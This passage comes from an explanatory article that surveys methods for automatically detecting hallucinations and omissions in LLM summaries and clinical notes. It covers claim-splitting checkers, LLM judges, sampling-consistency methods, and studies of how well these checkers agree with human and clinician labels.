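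These checkers can find omissions if the questions come from the source instead of the output. *QuestEval* (2021) uses questions from both. For example, a source question about what gives the patient a rash has the answer "penicillin", which is missing from the note. *LongSumEval* (2026) reports coverage separately, as the share of source questions that can be answered from the summary. With one question for each line of the consultation, the note would contain the answers about the pain, the diagnosis and the prescription, but not those about the rash, the date of the blood test or the busy telephone line, so its coverage would be three out of six. Adding the telephone complaint would raise coverage as much as adding the allergy, unless the checker gives some questions more weight.

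The early checkers used separate models for each step and were slow. Laban and colleagues found that two of them processed 23 and 34 documents a minute, while SummaC processed about 430 on the same hardware. Newer versions use general-purpose LLMs. *BanglaSummEval* (Rafid, Adib and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model to write the questions, answer them and decide how important each one is, and tests this method on Bangla summaries of educational and medical texts. Letting a model weight the questions is convenient, but few users will check the clinical judgements this involves, such as that penicillin matters and the telephone line doesn't.

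### Splitting an output into claims

Claim checking deals with the problem of sentences that are partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in ChatGPT's biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. Their checker first uses an LLM to rewrite the output as short statements with one piece of information each. It then finds the passages of the source most relevant to each statement and uses a model to decide whether they support it. The score is

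precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

Four of the seven claims in the invented note are supported, so its precision is 57%. Splitting "Blood test done and omeprazole 20 mg once a day prescribed" into two claims lets the checker reject the blood test and accept the prescription. The checker should also reject the examination finding. Whether the diagnosis counts as supported depends on whether the model that judges the claims requires the word "possibly". VeriFact, a checker for hospital text, uses the same method with the patient's record as the source.

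The splitting step can introduce errors. For example, "He stopped taking it in May" can't be checked on its own because it no longer shows who stopped taking what. Some checkers rewrite such claims to fill in the names, while others give the splitting model the neighbouring sentences as context. FActScore gives every claim equal weight, so a wrong dose lowers the score as much as a trivial error.

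Checkers also have to handle sentences that aren't claims of fact. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticised earlier methods for trying to verify everything, including statements that nobody could prove true or false. Their checker extracts only verifiable claims. But whether a sentence is verifiable depends on what it is checked against. "Call us if the pain gets worse" is advice, so it can't be checked against an encyclopedia, but a reviewer with the transcript can easily check whether the doctor said it.

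### Why recall needs a list

A note that consists of one correct sentence has 100% precision, regardless of what it leaves out. Min and colleagues illustrate this problem with a biography of Mary I of England. Wikipedia supports the biography's claims, but the biography describes her exclusion from the succession without explaining how she became queen.

Recall measures what is missing:

recall = required facts that the output contains ÷ all required facts

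As with an omission rate, the list of required facts can't come from the output, so someone has to write it or generate it from the source. In MedFactEval, a method for medical summaries, clinicians write it. For the invented consultation, a doctor might list the pain, the penicillin reaction, the possible diagnosis, the prescription and the planned blood test. The note gets the pain and the prescription right, so its recall is two out of five, or 40%. A doctor who also wanted the telephone complaint recorded would list six facts, which would lower the recall to two out of six, or about 33%.

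Researchers often combine the two measures in an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two. The note's F1 is 0.47. A note that recorded only the pain would have perfect precision but 20% recall, so its F1 would be 0.33.

### Checking text that has no source

When a user asks a chatbot for a biography and supplies no documents, there is no source to check the biography against, so FActScore uses Wikipedia. Min and colleagues chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, had three AI systems write their biographies, and paid freelancers to check every claim. A biography contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the system, and cost about $4 to check. Their automatic version finds relevant Wikipedia passages and prompts a model to label each claim true or false. They estimated that paying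 people to check the 6,500 biographies in their larger test would have cost $26,000.

The best automatic versions gave each system an average score within two percentage points of the freelancers', but that doesn't mean they judged individual claims well. A version that used ChatGPT as the judge was better on individual claims, but most of its mistakes were accepting claims that Wikipedia didn't support, so its averages were often too high. A version based on a smaller model made mistakes in both directions, and these largely cancelled out. The smaller model was therefore often better for comparing systems, but ChatGPT's verdicts are more useful for finding which claims are wrong.

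FActScore measures agreement with Wikipedia, which is an imperfect proxy for truth. One biography said that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*. The freelancers marked this as unsupported because Arbore's own page didn't mention it, although the newspaper's page did. True claims missing from Wikipedia would also count as errors, so the method suits well-documented people better than obscure ones.

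SAFE, which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, checks claims against Google search results instead of Wikipedia. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), it splits the text into claims, rewrites vague ones to make sense alone, and removes those that aren't relevant to the question. An LLM then writes search queries for each remaining claim and decides whether the results support it. Song and colleagues objected that the relevance step also removes many claims that could be checked. Removing a wrong claim at that step raises the score without making the text more accurate.

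SAFE also needs a measure of recall, but nobody has a list of every fact that belongs in an answer on an open topic. Instead, it uses a number, K, to represent how many facts a reader would want. Recall is the number of supported facts divided by K, with a maximum of 1, and F1@K combines precision and recall into one score. For example, an answer with 48 supported claims out of 60 has a precision of 0.80. If K is 64, its recall is 0.75 and its F1@64 is 0.77. Raising K to 178 lowers recall to 0.27 and gives an F1@178 of 0.40.

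The choice of K can therefore matter more than the accuracy of the answer. *HalluLens* (2025) cites results for older models in which GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision (92.8) but scored only 73.5 with K at 64, because it gave fewer supported facts. A model can raise its score by adding true details of any kind. *FactAlign* (2024) notes that SAFE's procedure adds a request to every prompt for as many details and examples as possible. Crediting every true detail equally may suit an encyclopedia entry, but a scribe scored this way would get as much credit for recording the busy telephone line as for recording the penicillin allergy.

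VeriScore instead sets K to the median number of supported claims in different models' answers on the same kind of topic. An answer then has good recall if it has about as many supported claims as the others, even if they all leave out the same thing. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) rejects K as a poor estimate of how many claims an answer should contain and reports the number of supported claims beside the precision. This seems better because readers can see both numbers, without a choice about length hidden in K.

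Searching for every claim is expensive. To save money, FactAlign's developers searched Wikipedia instead of Google, and found that their counts of supported and unsupported claims correlated closely with SAFE's (0.93 and 0.82). *VeriFastScore* (2025) trains a small model to extract and check all the claims in roughly one pass, given the search results.

These tools are still used, usually with newer models. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) uses FActScore, SAFE and two similar checkers to compare summaries with outside knowledge instead of only the source articles. All four scored human-written summaries higher than the models' summaries, by 0.04 to 0.13 on average. The paper suggests that people more often add true background on purpose, while models more often make details up. A checker that used only the article would mark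 both kinds of addition as unsupported.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge replaces the separate steps with a written instruction, which normally contains the source, the output, a description of what counts as an error, and the format for the verdict. Some instructions also include examples. FaithJudge, for instance, includes errors that people marked in other summaries of the same article.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies how rewording a judge's instructions changes its verdict, and includes several typical instructions. In one, the judge rates a summary's factual consistency from 1 to 5. A 4 means "minor inaccuracies", a 2 means "multiple factual errors" and a 1 means "Highly inconsistent, contains hallucinations". The invented note fits a 2 because it has several factual errors, but it also fits a 1 because it includes an invented examination. A long and otherwise perfect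 summary with one small invented detail could get a 4 or a 1. Another version is clearer because it allows a 5 only if the source fully implies every statement.

Under the first instruction, the judge must also consider whether the summary contains only facts from the source, invents details or misrepresents anything. All three questions are about what the summary contains, so the missing allergy doesn't affect the score. An instruction can include a question about omissions, but experiments with planted errors show that judges still miss many omissions.

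LLM judges should do well on the other three errors. A judge can read the whole consultation at once, so it can check a sentence that combines two lines. It can also use background knowledge, such as that a doctor can't feel an abdomen by telephone. It should catch the missing "possibly" if its prompt defines a change in certainty as an error. Without that rule, it could reasonably accept "acid reflux" as close enough.

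A single score from 1 to 5 for the whole document is quick to produce and easy to average, but a doctor who learns that a note scored 2 still has to find the errors. The judge can instead copy out the exact words that are wrong, identify the line of the source that contradicts them and name the type of error. For the blood test, it would copy "Blood test done", cite line 5 and label the error a contradiction. A simple program can confirm that the quoted words appear in the note, and a person can check the verdict in seconds. Researchers can also compare the marked words with those marked by human readers, which they can't do with a single score. An omission leaves no words in the note to mark, so the judge must be told to quote the source instead.

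LLM judges can be slow, and their verdicts can change when the model does. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that a checker running on GPT-4 took up to 35 seconds for a source of about 4,000 tokens, compared with 0.6 seconds for HHEM on a consumer graphics card. Vectara also ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges with a prompt from earlier research and got very different results from the published ones, which it attributed to OpenAI's updates to the models. Vectara sells a competing product, and both GPT models are old, but a study that doesn't record the exact version of its judge will still be hard to repeat.

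Smaller models trained only for checking can reduce the cost. In *FaithLens*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to take a document and a claim and return a verdict with an explanation. A larger model wrote the training explanations, and the researchers kept those that came with the correct verdict and made the small model more confident of it. They then rewarded the small model for correct verdicts and for explanations that helped an untrained model reach the correct verdict. They report that FaithLens outperformed GPT-5.2 on average across 12 test datasets, at much lower cost. FaithLens checks one claim at a time, so a note has to be split into claims first.

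### Comparing repeated samples

The last method compares a model's answers to the same question asked several times, so it needs neither a source nor a search engine. If the model has learned a fact well, it should give the same fact each time, whereas guesses will probably vary.

In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) tested this on biographies and similar passages by GPT-3. They generated each passage once, then 20 more times at a setting that makes the output more varied. In the best of their five versions, they asked an LLM whether each extra passage supported each sentence of the original. A sentence's score is the share of "no" answers, so a sentence that 16 of the 20 passages don't support gets 0.8 and is probably a hallucination. Checking 1,908 sentences against 20 passages each took about 38,000 questions, which at 2023 prices cost about $200 with GPT-3 or $20 with ChatGPT,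 in addition to the cost of generating the extra passages.

A scribe's developer could do the same by generating 20 more notes from one consultation. If only three of them mentioned a soft abdomen, the invented finding would stand out. But the model may write "abdomen soft" nearly every time, because notes about stomach pain so often contain it, and then the checker would accept it. The model may also drop "possibly" from every note, and the checker would miss that too. The missing allergy would go unnoticed even if all 20 new notes recorded it, because SelfCheckGPT only checks sentences in the original note. A correct detail can also look suspicious if most of the new notes leave it out. Another version of SelfCheckGPT reduces this problem by using an entailment model and counting only contradictions, since leaving a detail out doesn't contradict it.

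Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a related method for answers to questions. Their checker generates several answers and groups those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong in the same group if an entailment model finds that each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The checker then calculates

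entropy = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of answers in each group and the sum covers all the groups. If ten answers all mean the same thing, the entropy is zero. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes gave the correct variant, G12C, and sometimes G12D. A five-five split would give an entropy of 0.69.

A whole biography is harder to check because two versions may cover different parts of a person's life without disagreeing. The checker therefore splits the biography into claims, generates questions that each claim would answer, and has the original model answer each question three more times. It groups those answers with the original claim and averages the entropy over the questions. The grouping can be too strict. A model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched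 its digital service. The checker put these in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method detects only arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next. A model that learned a common misconception in training will repeat it every time and get an entropy of zero. Researchers are still developing the approach. One part of *SelfCheck-Eval*, for example, looks for words that are rare across the samples. When a source is available, however, checking against it is usually better. Manakul and colleagues repeated their yes-or-no check with the opening paragraph of the relevant Wikipedia article in place of the 20 samples. The correlation with human ratings of whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86, and each sentence needed one question instead of 20.

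## How well automatic checkers agree with people

To test an automatic checker, researchers run it on outputs that people have already checked for errors and compare the two sets of verdicts. Published results range from near-perfect agreement to little better than chance. Much of this variation comes from which outputs the researchers chose and how they turned the verdicts into a score.

### Scoring a checker against human marks

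Suppose people find a hallucination in 20 of 100 summaries. A checker flags 12 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80.

| | Checker flags it | Checker passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People found a hallucination | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| People found none | 8 | 72 | 80 |

The checker agrees with the people on 84 summaries, but a program that never flagged anything would agree with them on 80. Researchers therefore prefer scores that give such a program little or no credit.

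| Score | Calculation | This checker | Never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (12 + 72) ÷ 100 | 84% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | (60% + 90%) ÷ 2 | 75% | 50% |
| F1 for hallucinations | precision 0.60, recall 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | (0.60 + 0.90) ÷ 2 | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) | 0.50 | 0 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity (12 of 20) and specificity (72 of 80), so random guessing scores 50%. Precision is the share of a checker's flags that are correct, and recall is another name for sensitivity. Macro F1 averages the F1 for hallucinated summaries with the F1 for clean ones.

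F1 depends on how common errors are. If only 50 of 1,000 summaries had hallucinations, the same checker would catch 30 of them and wrongly flag 95 clean ones. Its balanced accuracy would still be 75%, but its F1 for hallucinations would fall from 0.60 to 0.34. F1 scores from datasets with very different error rates are therefore hard to compare.

### FaithBench: summaries that divide the checkers

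*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested checkers on deliberately difficult cases. Many of the researchers worked at Vectara, the company that makes HHEM. They reasoned that programs already catch obvious hallucinations, so experts should spend their time on the rest. They took summaries by ten models from Vectara's public leaderboard, ran five checkers on them, and kept the passages for which the checkers disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed passages with stray captions, advertisements and similar problems, 66 passages and 660 summaries remained, though a later version has 750 summaries. Most of the passages are under 400 words, and some were designed to trick models, for example by combining facts about two people in the same profession.

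Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the words they thought were wrong. Two or three of them read each summary. They labelled a hallucination "benign" if common knowledge or logic supported it and a reader would accept it, such as a summary adding that Belfast is in Northern Ireland when the article mentions only the city. They used "questionable" for cases on which reasonable people might differ and "unwanted" for clear hallucinations that weren't benign.

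Models rank differently depending on which of these labels are counted. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted hallucination in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models. When all three labels were counted, its rate rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh. These rates apply only to the difficult cases, so they don't show how often the models hallucinate in ordinary use. The annotators also found the middle labels hard to apply. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, was 0.75 for summaries that were either consistent or unwanted, but 0.58 when questionable cases became a third category. Both scores were measured after the annotators had discussed their differences; beforehand, agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

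For the main test, Bao and colleagues counted a summary as hallucinated if its worst label was unwanted or questionable.

| Checker | Helped choose the cases? | Balanced accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo as judge | No | 57.7% | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o as judge | Yes | 56.3% | 0.41 |
| HHEM-2.1 (commercial) | No | 55.7% | 0.41 |
| MiniCheck (small trained model) | No | 55.0% | 0.53 |
| TrueTeacher (Google) | Yes | 54.2% | 0.39 |
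| HHEM-2.1-Open | Yes | 51.4% | 0.32 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Yes | 44.9% | 0.37 |

Selecting summaries on which checkers disagreed explains some of these low scores. When two checkers disagree about a summary, exactly one of them is right, so over many such summaries their accuracy must average 50%. With five checkers, the average can differ from 50%, but not by much. The checkers that weren't used in the selection are better evidence, and they scored only slightly higher. They aren't fully independent, though, since GPT-4 Turbo is closely related to GPT-4o and probably makes many of the same mistakes. The results show that these summaries were very hard for the checkers of 2024, not that those checkers were wrong about half of all summaries.

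### FaithJudge: showing the judge marked examples

Many of the same researchers then tried to improve LLM judges by giving them annotated examples. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes their method, FaithJudge, in which an LLM judges one summary of an article after reading the other nine, with the annotators' marks and labels. The best judge without examples, OpenAI's o3-mini, had a balanced accuracy of 68.8% on FaithBench, which rose to 84.0% with them. GPT-4o rose from 65.9% to 79.5%, but the small model Llama 3.1 8B didn't improve.

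The 68.8% is not comparable with the 57.7% in the earlier table because the scoring changed. Tamber and colleagues used the majority label instead of the worst one and left out summaries labelled benign or questionable. GPT-4o with nearly the same prompt scored 56.3% under the old rules and 62.5% under the new ones, on a slightly larger set of articles. Changes in the scoring and the choice of articles can therefore produce about six points of apparent progress without a better checker.

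Their counts for o3-mini include the cases they left out of the score:

| Annotators' label | Judge flags it | Judge passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 322 | 74 |
| Questionable | 38 | 29 |
| Benign | 34 | 50 |
| Consistent | 27 | 176 |

The top and bottom rows give a sensitivity of 81% and a specificity of 87%, for a balanced accuracy of 84%. If questionable cases count as hallucinated and benign ones as clean, roughly as in the original study, balanced accuracy falls to 78%. So the examples did help, and excluding the questionable and benign cases adds only about six points to the final score.

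But the method can only be used when people have already marked other summaries of the same article. That is practical for a leaderboard that gives every new model the same articles, but not for a clinic, where each consultation is new and there are no marked notes to show the judge. Part of the gain probably comes from models making the same mistake about the same article, so the judge only has to recognise an error that people have already marked.

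### Errors in the human labels

Tamber and colleagues noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench. When a label is wrong, a correct answer from a checker counts as an error, so the measured agreement can understate the checker's accuracy.

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in the original labels of two older collections of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. They ran GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on both and picked out the summaries where the two models and the original label did not all agree. Two people then judged all 41 of these cases in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. When both models disagreed with the label, the final decision matched the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval.

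The adjudication changed 22 of QAGS-C's 235 labels, or 9%, as calculated from the published percentages, so a perfect checker would have scored only 91% against the original labels. With the adjudicated labels, Gemini's accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2%, and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%.

These gains are probably overstated. The two adjudicators were co-authors, and they saw each model's explanation before deciding, but the original annotators' reasons weren't available. If the adjudicators couldn't agree, a majority vote settled the label, and the models had two of the five votes. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which both models agreed with the original label, so any errors shared by the models and annotators stayed in the data. The study is good evidence that the labels contain errors, but weaker evidence of how accurate the models are.

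Clinicians' labels can also miss errors, which lowers a checker's measured accuracy. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, from the scribe company Suki AI, clinicians checked 1,878 sentences in 40 human-written notes from a public collection and found 44 with hallucinations. An LLM judge caught 86% of these, but only 21% of its flags matched the clinicians' marks, for an F1 of 0.34. After a clinician reviewed all 150 disagreements, the number of confirmed hallucinated sentences rose to 102 and the unchanged judge's F1 rose to 0.72.

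This reviewer could also see the judge's output, and may have been too willing to accept it. But another clinician, who relabelled ten of the notes without seeing that output, also marked more errors than the first readers. So the first readers probably missed many errors, and the judge's true F1 is likely between 0.34 and 0.72.

### Finding the exact words

A checker may be right that a summary contains an error but mark the wrong words. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, combined six human-marked datasets into a test of whether checkers can find the words that people marked. It has 6,461 examples, including summaries, translations, biographies and answers to questions. Here are the word-level F1 scores of three checkers on its three sets of summaries:

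| Checker | RAGTruth | Pre-LLM systems | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| PsiloQA, trained on artificial errors | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 mini, with a prompt | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.39 |

A checker that scores well on the kind of data it was trained on may not do as well on other data. A checker trained on RAGTruth, a collection of LLM outputs with the hallucinations marked, does very well on new examples from that collection. But only 3% of the words in RAGTruth's summaries are hallucinated, compared with 47% in summaries by older systems, and the checker flags too little of the text in those older summaries. A checker trained on PsiloQA has the opposite problem. Because 96% of its training examples contain hallucinations, it flags too much when errors are rare. A hospital that buys a trained checker should therefore test it on the hospital's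 own notes.

GPT-5 mini's scores are more even but modest, partly because it and people disagreed about where an error begins and ends. Its marks overlapped with 75% of the passages people had marked, but were often much longer or shorter. Huang and Lane used a newer model, GPT-5.4, to sort the passages that GPT-5 mini missed entirely, and it attributed 64% of them to labelling errors by people. Most of the rest were subtle errors, such as overgeneralisations and unsupported details. If this sorting is right, GPT-5 mini missed only about 11% of the genuine errors. But no person checked the sorting, and both models come from OpenAI, so they may make the same mistakes.

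### True additions and simple measures

Benign hallucinations are a particular problem for LLM judges, because a judge may rely on its own knowledge and accept a true statement that isn't in the source. *Evaluating LLMs’ Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding short descriptions to correct news summaries. One version might call Belfast "a city of the United Kingdom", which is true but not in the article, and another "a city in America". A judge had to sort 1,336 summaries by whether they had a true addition, a false one or neither. GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for random guessing. Letting it look up evidence in several steps raised the score only to 0.50.

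The researchers examined 30 mistakes that GPT-4o made when reasoning step by step. In 19, it judged the summary error-free because it relied on its own knowledge or assumed that the article contained the added fact. The models are old and the additions are artificial, but GPT-4o also scored only 0.42 to 0.45 with the same two methods on real summaries marked by people. In a medical record, a judge with good medical knowledge could make the same mistake by accepting a plausible diagnosis that no doctor had made.

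Simple measures sometimes agree with people almost as well as more complex ones. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, studied short promotional summaries of hotels for the travel site trivago. For 120 of them, about 20 people each said whether the text contained an error. The share of a summary's words that also appeared in the hotel's description correlated at 0.63 with those judgements, compared with 0.67 for a recent entailment model and 0.08 for an older one.

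ROUGE did much worse on the BBC summaries described earlier, but there it compared each summary with a reference text, while the hotel measure compared each summary with its source. The hotel errors were also easy to catch by counting words. For example, one summary of a Dubai hotel mentioned views across the Hudson River, but the word "Hudson" isn't in the hotel's description.

The paper also concludes that LLMs are unreliable judges of these texts, but it tested them on different and much worse data. Crowd workers marked errors in 496 summaries, and only 24% of the workers passed two simple attention checks. trivago's experts reviewed a sample of the marks and found no real error in about half of them. The marks from two groups of workers agreed with an F1 of only 0.11 to 0.34, depending on the length of the description and how strictly the researchers compared the marks. GPT-4o marked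 far more errors than the workers and o3-mini marked far fewer, but the workers' labels are too poor to show that counting words beats an LLM judge.

### Agreement on clinical text

Results for clinical text look better. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom et al., 2026), a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a test of VeriFact, which checks statements against a patient's record. For each of 100 patients, VeriFact's developers used two accounts of the hospital stay, one by a clinician and one by an LLM. Three clinicians spent a total of 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements from these accounts, or about seven minutes of clinician time per statement. The best version of VeriFact matched the clinicians' final labels on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims.

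The clinicians agreed with each other on between 66.6% and 88.5% of statements, depending on the type. These figures don't show that VeriFact is more reliable than a clinician, because it is easier to match a group's final label than an individual's. If two clinicians are each right about 90% of yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree only 82% of the time. VeriFact often rejected statements from the clinicians' own accounts, because clinicians mention things they know about a patient that aren't in the record.

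*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison with individual doctors. Senior physicians chose three key facts for each of 30 hospital patients, such as a new diagnosis or an essential follow-up. Seven physicians then decided whether each fact was present in summaries by two AI systems, and a jury of ten LLMs did the same by majority vote. The jury's kappa against the physicians' majority was 0.81 for one system and 0.75 for the other. For the first system, a single physician's kappa against the other six averaged 0.67.

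These figures are uncertain because there were only 90 decisions per system. The jury's advantage over a single physician was 15 points for the first system (95% confidence interval −1 to 29) and 2 points for the second (−11 to 15). The paper describes the jury as "non-inferior" in both cases, meaning no more than ten points worse, but the second interval includes a deficit of 11 points.

The jury also had an easier job than most checkers because it knew which three facts to look for. The test against the physicians covered only whether those facts were present, so it could not show whether the jury would find an invented examination or an important omission that nobody had put on the list.

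Genovese and colleagues compared o3-mini's ratings with clinicians' ratings on PDSQI-9, a scale for scoring summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation. The intraclass correlation was 0.82. This statistic compares the variation between the items rated with the variation between raters, and equals 1 if the raters always give the same score. o3-mini took 22 seconds per summary and the clinicians took about ten minutes, so the result is useful to anyone who wants to track average quality quickly. But it is only weak evidence that o3-mini finds the same errors as clinicians, because two raters can give a summary the same accuracy score while having different errors in mind.

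The same review suggests that agreement depends heavily on what the checker is asked to judge. In a study of answers to patients' questions, five LLM judges agreed with clinicians an average of 98% of the time on whether an answer fitted the scientific consensus, but only 68% of the time on whether it left something out. On omissions, one judge agreed with clinicians 13% of the time.

### Five judges with the same instructions

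When no human marks exist, researchers can still compare judges with each other. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used the same prompts to ask five judges whether each piece of feedback for dental-hygiene students contained an invented or unsupported claim. All five judges checked the same feedback, which consisted of 200 pieces from each of two small models, one based on Granite and one on Qwen.

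| Judge | Share flagged, Granite-based model | Share flagged, Qwen-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.5% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39% |

Across the five judges, the highest flagging rate for the Granite-based model is six times the lowest, and for the Qwen-based model nearly nine times. A company could make its product look much better or worse just by changing the judge. All five judges flagged the Qwen-based model more often, but for four of them the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

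Even the two strongest judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, often disagreed. They gave the same verdict on 80.5% of the feedback, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only about 0.47. GPT-6.1 Sol raised 39 flags that no other judge supported. Because no dental expert has graded the feedback, it is unclear whether these are false alarms or real errors that the other four judges missed.

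### How high and low agreement fit together

How often a checker agrees with people depends on how many hard cases the test contains, and most sentences in a summary or note are easy to check. A checker that judges 97% of 900 easy sentences and 55% of 100 hard ones correctly will agree with people on 92.8% of the total, even though it is hardly better than guessing on the hard ones. FaithBench consists mostly of hard cases, while a sample of ordinary hospital text has many more easy ones. Tamber and colleagues show the effect with GPT-4o, which, using the same prompt, had a balanced accuracy of 80% to 85% on three other collections of summaries and 62.5% on FaithBench.

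Averaging can also hide disagreement, as it did when Min and colleagues' smaller model checked biographies. In the first table of this section, people found hallucinations in 20 summaries and the checker flagged 20, so the rate is 20% either way. But eight of the checker's flags were wrong, and it missed eight summaries that did contain hallucinations. A judge that is too strict or too lenient, as at least some of the five must be, will get the average wrong as well.

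Disagreement between judges can help find hard cases. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an expert reviewed 100 claims that an automatic checker had accepted and found five errors. All were close to the truth. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats a minute where the guideline has 170. Of the 11 claims that a second judge disputed, three (27.3%) were wrong, compared with 2.2% of those picked at random. These numbers are small, but the second judge had rejected three of the five errors and called a fourth unverifiable, so a clinician who reviewed only the claims that judge questioned would have found four of the five.

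## Experiments with planted errors

When a test relies on errors marked by human readers, it counts any real error that a checker finds and the readers missed as a false alarm. Researchers can avoid this by planting errors themselves. They take a text they believe is correct, change one thing and record the change. They can then measure a checker's sensitivity on the altered texts and its false-alarm rate on the unaltered ones. The same method works for testing human reviewers.

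Planted errors may not resemble natural ones. A planted error is usually a single edit of a kind chosen in advance, while an AI scribe that mistranscribes a recording may make several errors at once. A checker's score on planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how many errors it will catch in a clinic. The score is more useful for showing which kinds of error the checker tends to miss.

### Wrong statements in clinical notes

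Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024) published *MEDEC*, a set of 3,848 clinical texts, 2,093 of which contain exactly one planted error. They made most of the texts from medical exam questions by writing either the right answer or a wrong one into the patient's story. In one text, a woman with stiff, painful hands after a respiratory infection receives methotrexate instead of prednisone, the correct answer. The other 488 texts are real hospital notes. Medical students planted an error in half of these, and each error had to contradict at least two other parts of the note.

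About half of the 925 test texts contain an error, so guessing would be right about half the time. The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, classified 70.2% correctly, compared with 79.6% and 71.6% for two doctors who judged 569 of the texts. When they also had to identify the wrong sentence, the model scored 65.6%, close to the doctors' 65.9% and 66.8%. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may well do better than the doctors.

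The test also requires a corrected sentence, which is scored by its similarity to a stored correction. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, one doctor averaged 0.45 and the other 0.71, although they had found the wrong sentence about equally often. Some of that gap may come from differences in wording, a common problem when scoring against reference texts.

MEDEC is still in use, for example in the test suite *Medmarks* (2026). *MedErrBench* (2026) criticises the field's dependence on MEDEC because it covers one language and few types of error, and *MEDIC* (2024) lists the limit of one error per note as a weakness. For scribes, a bigger problem is that MEDEC has no transcripts or omissions. A checker can find its errors only by noticing that a statement is medically wrong or doesn't fit the rest of the note. "Diagnosis: acid reflux" in the invented scribe's note would pass, because only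 the transcript shows that the doctor was unsure.

### Building notes with a known omission

In August 2026, Fox and colleagues at Composo, which sells evaluation software, released a set of notes with planted omissions. Clinicians' own notes could not serve as a complete reference for counting what a scribe left out, because they have gaps and errors too. The researchers' AI auditor found 10.7 material discrepancies per note in the British collection mentioned earlier and 7.1 per note in an American one, and all 98 notes had at least one. Missing facts were the most common kind. Some notes also recorded a doctor's guess as a firm diagnosis, for example by dropping the "i think" from "i think you've got a little contusion".

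The auditor was strict, and the British notes are brief by design, so many of the omissions may be reasonable. They still make the notes a poor reference for scoring scribes. If the clinician left out an allergy, a scribe that also leaves it out loses no marks, and one that records it may lose marks for adding something.

The researchers therefore built their answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each consultation, with a supporting quotation for each, and three AI critics checked the list. On 27 consultations the researchers had written themselves, this procedure recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had put in. They then used the lists to repair the clinicians' notes, but 17 of the 98 repaired notes still failed the strictest check.

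Removing a fact from a note was harder than the researchers expected, because clinical notes repeat information. For example, both the history and the assessment may mention chest pain. Of 1,791 facts, 32% appeared in more than one place. The researchers made 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact from a note, and a panel of AI models accepted only 71 of the results. In most of the others, some trace remained or the note no longer read naturally.

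The finished set has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy that contains one error. The researchers set five aside because they had used those consultations to develop prompts, which left these 495:

| Change to the clean note | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Fact removed completely | 150 |
| Fact removed, but a fragment of it remains | 86 |
| Main statement removed, but the fact appears in full elsewhere | 57 |
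| False or unsupported statement added | 95 |
| Existing statement altered | 107 |

### How well LLM judges did

Fox and colleagues tested eight versions of an LLM judge, all running on the same GPT model. Some versions checked only whether the transcript supported the note, while others also looked for missing information. Some gave a yes-or-no verdict and others a score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran each version once or eight times.

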